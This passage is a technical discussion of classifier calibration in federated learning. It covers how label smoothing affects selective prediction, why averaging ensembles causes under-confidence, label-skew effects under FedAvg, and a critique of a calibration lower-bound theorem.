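Xia and colleagues found that smoothing makes this ranking worse. They trained two kinds of ImageNet classifier and a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, varying only the smoothing weight. The ranking got worse as the weight increased, even where smoothing improved accuracy over all images. When they allowed at most 1% errors among accepted ImageNet predictions, the smoothed models had to reject almost all of them.

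The damage was greater on unfamiliar images. Xia and colleagues combined 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes, then accepted only the 10% of predictions with the highest confidence:

| Training labels | Photographs accepted | Wrong | Sketches accepted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 7,940 | 1.2% | 1,148 | 6.4% |
| Smoothed, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 7,422 | 2.3% | 1,666 | 17.8% |
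| Smoothed, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 6,808 | 3.3% | 2,280 | 24.1% |
| Smoothed, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 6,726 | 3.8% | 2,362 | 27.4% |

The error rate over all accepted images rose from 1.8% with hard labels to 5.2% with a smoothing weight of 0.1, a common choice.

The gradients suggest why. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, smoothing adds 0.09 to the gradient on the largest logit if that logit belongs to the labelled class, which pushes the logit down. If the model's top class is wrong, smoothing subtracts 0.01, which pushes the logit up slightly. So if the model is equally confident on two kinds of image, but usually right on the first and usually wrong on the second, smoothing holds back the top logit more on the first kind, and right predictions lose confidence relative to wrong ones. As they expected, Xia and colleagues found that on test images, at the same confidence, the smoothed network's largest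 logit tended to be higher when the prediction was wrong, while with hard labels there was little difference.

That trace also makes a repair possible through logit normalisation, which divides the logits by a measure of their overall size and ranks predictions by the largest result. Among predictions with the same confidence, it gives a lower score to those with a higher top logit, which are more often wrong. It recovered most of what was lost to smoothing and did little for networks trained on hard labels. It needs labelled held-out data to choose the measure of size.

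None of these experiments is federated, but the results on sketches are worrying for label skew, because a client's model is also a poor fit for the classes missing from its data. If clients smooth their labels and the global model defers uncertain cases to a person, a lower ECE would not be enough to show that the smoothing helped.

### Averaging predictions lowers confidence

Suppose three models classify images into two equally common classes. Each is right 80% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.8, so each is perfectly calibrated. Suppose also that they make their mistakes independently. Averaging their predictions gives:

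| Case | Share of images | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 52% | 0.80 | 98.5% |
| Two against one | 48% | 0.60 | 80.0% |
| All images | 100% | 0.70 | 89.6% |

Averaging raises accuracy by almost 10 percentage points and lowers confidence by about as much. The averaged model is under-confident in both cases. When three models each give the same class a probability of 0.8, their agreement is much stronger evidence than one model's prediction, but their average is still 0.8.

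Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, prove a general version of this for two classes. Let $p$ be a model's probability for the first class, and let $y$ be 1 if that class is right and 0 if not. Define

$$D(p) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-p)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big]$$

The first term is the model's actual squared error, and the second is the error it would have if its probabilities were right. $D$ is zero for a calibrated model and negative for an under-confident one. For an average with weights $w_i$,

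$$D\Big(\sum_i w_i p_i\Big) = \sum_i w_i D(p_i) - \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\, \mathbb{E}\big[(p_i - p_j)^2\big]$$

The last term is positive unless the models give identical predictions. Therefore, if every model is calibrated, their average is under-confident, and the under-confidence grows as the models differ more. In the example above, $D$ falls from 0 to −0.077.

Rahaman and Thiery also measured the effect on CIFAR-100:

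| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% |
| Average of their predictions | 78.4% | 5.9% |
| Single networks, each with temperature scaling | 70.8% | 2.1% |
| Average of the scaled predictions | 78.4% | 13.2% |
| Average first, then temperature scaling | 78.4% | 3.4% |

The single networks were over-confident, so averaging improved their calibration. Once each network was well calibrated, averaging made the error six times as large.

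Another of their experiments is closer to smoothing at the clients, because they trained the networks on soft labels from mixup. With only 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, a single network had an ECE of 20.7% on hard labels and 7.0% with mixup. Averaging 30 mixup networks raised accuracy from 66.5% to 70.7%, but it also raised the ECE to 13.9%. A small ensemble caused most of this harm. In a test of ensemble size, the ECE was 7.3% with one network, 12.4% with four and 13.9% with fifteen.

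Wu and Gales reach a similar conclusion for any number of classes. An ensemble can never be more confident than its members are on average, because the class with the highest average probability need not be every member's first choice. If the members and the ensemble are all calibrated on the same group of images, the ensemble's accuracy on that group therefore can't exceed the members' average accuracy. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still ranks ensembles of independently trained networks as the standard to beat for uncertainty estimates, but notes that their apparent advantage shrinks once the members are calibrated.

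This weakens the case for smoothing at every client. If hard-label clients are moderately over-confident and make different mistakes, averaging may remove much of the excess confidence, and adding smoothing may make the global model under-confident. Rahaman and Thiery recommend fitting one temperature after averaging. The best temperature in their experiments was always below 1, so the correction made the averaged predictions more confident. A federated server would need labelled held-out data to fit it, and Peng et al. and Chu et al. both point out that privacy often rules that out.

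### Calibration to each client's class mix

Label skew causes a different error, which occurs even when every client is calibrated on its own data. A calibrated client's logit gap between two classes is the sum of the evidence in the image and the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes in that client's data. The second term is wrong for clients with a different class ratio.

The global model can be over-confident even when every client is perfectly calibrated on its own data. The smudged digit that is equally typical of a 3 and an 8 is again an example, this time with two clients of equal size. On the first client, 99% of these digits are 3s, and on the second, half are. The calibrated confidences in "3" are therefore 0.99 and 0.5, which correspond to logit gaps of $\ln 99 = 4.60$ and 0. If averaging the client models also averages their logit gaps, the global model has a gap of 2.30 and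 gives "3" a probability of 0.91, but only 74.5% of such digits in the pooled data are 3s.

Smoothing reduces this error. With two classes and $\alpha = 0.05$, the first client's best prediction falls from 0.99 to 0.966 and its gap from 4.60 to 3.33. The second client's prediction stays at 0.5. The global model then gives "3" a probability of 0.84, which is still too high but closer to 0.745. Smoothing therefore improves the global model's calibration on the clients' combined data, although it makes the first client slightly under-confident on its own data.

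Logit adjustment avoids this disagreement, but the global model then predicts as if all classes were equally common and gives "3" a probability of 0.5. By contrast, Chu and colleagues note that a penalty on miscalibration, applied with equal strength at every client, calibrates each local model only to that client's own data.

### Three clients and one image

The two effects can be followed through one round of FedAvg. Suppose three clients have equal amounts of data and two classes, A and B. Their networks compute the same features $h$ for every image and differ only in the final linear layer. If $v_i$ is the difference between client $i$'s weights for A and for B, the logit gap on client $i$ is $v_i \cdot h$. The server averages the weights, so the global model's gap is

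$$\frac{v_1 + v_2 + v_3}{3} \cdot h = \frac{v_1 \cdot h + v_2 \cdot h + v_3 \cdot h}{3}$$

Averaging the weights is the same as averaging the logits in this case.

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the smoothed target is 0.975 for the labelled class and 0.025 for the other, which corresponds to a logit gap of $\ln 39 = 3.66$. Suppose all three client models are as confident on a new image as on their training images, but the first two classify it as A and the third as B. The gaps are then +3.66, +3.66 and −3.66. Their average is 1.22, which gives A a probability of 0.77.

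Hard labels do not hold the gap at a particular value. If its size has reached 10, the three gaps are +10, +10 and −10, their average is 3.33 and the confidence is 0.97. A size of 5 would give a confidence of 0.84, and a size of 20 would give 0.999.

Smoothing would barely change the confidence of an ensemble that averaged the three clients' predictions instead of their weights. Its probability for A would be 0.66 with smoothed labels and 0.67 with hard ones, because two probabilities near 1 and one near 0 average to about two thirds. Smoothing matters much more when the server averages logits, because a hard-label client can have a very large logit gap, but its probability can't exceed 1.

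Whether 0.77 or 0.97 is better calibrated depends on how often the majority is right when the clients split two to one. If it is right 75% of the time, the smoothed model's 0.77 is nearly perfect and the hard-label model's 0.97 is badly over-confident. If it is right 95% of the time, the hard-label model is closer. The two models are equally far off at about 87%.

The images on which all three clients agree matter too. The smoothed model gives them a confidence of 0.975, and the hard-label model gives them more than 0.9999. Suppose these make up 80% of the test images and the clients are right on 98% of them:

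| How often the majority is right on split images | ECE, smoothed labels | ECE, hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| 95% | 4.0% | 1.9% |

Smoothing can look clearly better or clearly worse with the same labels and logit gaps. A single temperature could not fully correct the smoothed model in the second case, because the split images need much more sharpening than the unanimous ones. Wu and Gales investigate separate temperatures for different confidence ranges, which could treat the two groups differently.

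Label skew affects how often the majority is right. If two clients have no Bs in their data, their models may classify every B as an A and outvote the model from the one client that has Bs. Smoothing lowers the global model's confidence in that mistake from 0.97 to 0.77 but does not correct it. If the third client lacks the right class instead, the majority is right and the hard-label model's confidence is more appropriate. Client size also matters. If the third client held half of all the data, its gap would cancel the other two, and both global models would have a confidence of 0.5.

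### When the clients' features differ

In real federated training, clients usually change every layer, so the average of their weights does not give the average of their logits. Even a very small network shows this. Let the logit gap be $a \cdot b$, where $a$ is a weight in the first layer and $b$ a weight in the second, for an input of 1. Two clients can have the same gap and still produce very different global models:

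| First client ($a$, $b$) | Second client ($a$, $b$) | Gap on each client | Gap after averaging the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 1, 6 | 6, 1 | 6 | 12.25 |
| 2, 3 | −2, −3 | 6 | 0 |

In the second row, the global model is more confident than either client, although the clients agree completely. In the third row, it assigns every class the same probability. Since all clients start each round from the same weights, such extreme differences are unlikely after short local training. Longer training and stronger skew make the approximation worse.

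The ensemble results therefore apply to FedAvg only by analogy. They apply more directly to federated distillation, where the server averages predictions. In FedAvg, smoothing limits the logit gap that minimizes each client's loss on its own images, but it does not limit the gap in the averaged network.

### A lower bound on global calibration error

Peng and colleagues, whose FedCal method averages confidence corrections fitted by the clients, also offer a theorem about why federated models are poorly calibrated. It says that there are loss functions for which the global model after $R$ rounds of FedAvg has a calibration error of at least order

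$$\frac{\sqrt{G/2}}{\mu R^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the curvature of the loss, as in the bound by Karimireddy and colleagues, but $G$ is now a cap on label skew: no client's class frequencies may have a KL divergence of more than $G$ from the pooled ones. The calibration error is the root mean square of the gap between confidence and accuracy. The proof covers two classes and has four steps:

1. The model that minimises the hard-label loss on the pooled data gives the true probabilities, so its calibration error is zero.
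2. If the clients' class frequencies differ by a limited amount, so do their gradients. This step assumes that images of the same class have similar features on every client, so that the gradients differ only in the last layer.
3. By the result of Karimireddy and colleagues on client drift, FedAvg can then remain some distance from the best model after $R$ rounds.
4. That distance is also a distance between the global model's predictions and the true probabilities, which the proof treats as calibration error.

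Peng and colleagues conclude that calibration error has a lower bound even when label skew is limited. But the bound shrinks with the square of the number of rounds, so going from 10 rounds to 100 divides it by 100, and it approaches zero as training continues. The bound describes how fast calibration can improve in a bad case and does not prove that some error must remain permanently.

The theorem also applies only to some loss functions, which may not include the loss of a neural network. $G$ is only an upper bound, so clients with identical class frequencies satisfy the assumption for any positive $G$, even though label skew causes no drift between them. The theorem can't be used to calculate the error for a particular set of clients.

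The last step of the proof has a more serious gap, because it infers a large calibration error from a large distance between the model's predictions and the true probabilities. That distance is only an upper limit on calibration error. For example, a model that gives every image the same class, with a confidence equal to that class's frequency, is calibrated even though its predictions can be far from the true probabilities for individual images. The link between client drift and poor calibration remains plausible, but this proof does not establish it.

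The theorem does not compare hard with soft labels, and its first step fails for smoothed labels. With two classes and $\alpha = 0.05$, the model that minimises the smoothed loss on the pooled data gives a probability of 0.88 to a class whose true probability is 0.9. This model would be under-confident on such images even without client drift.
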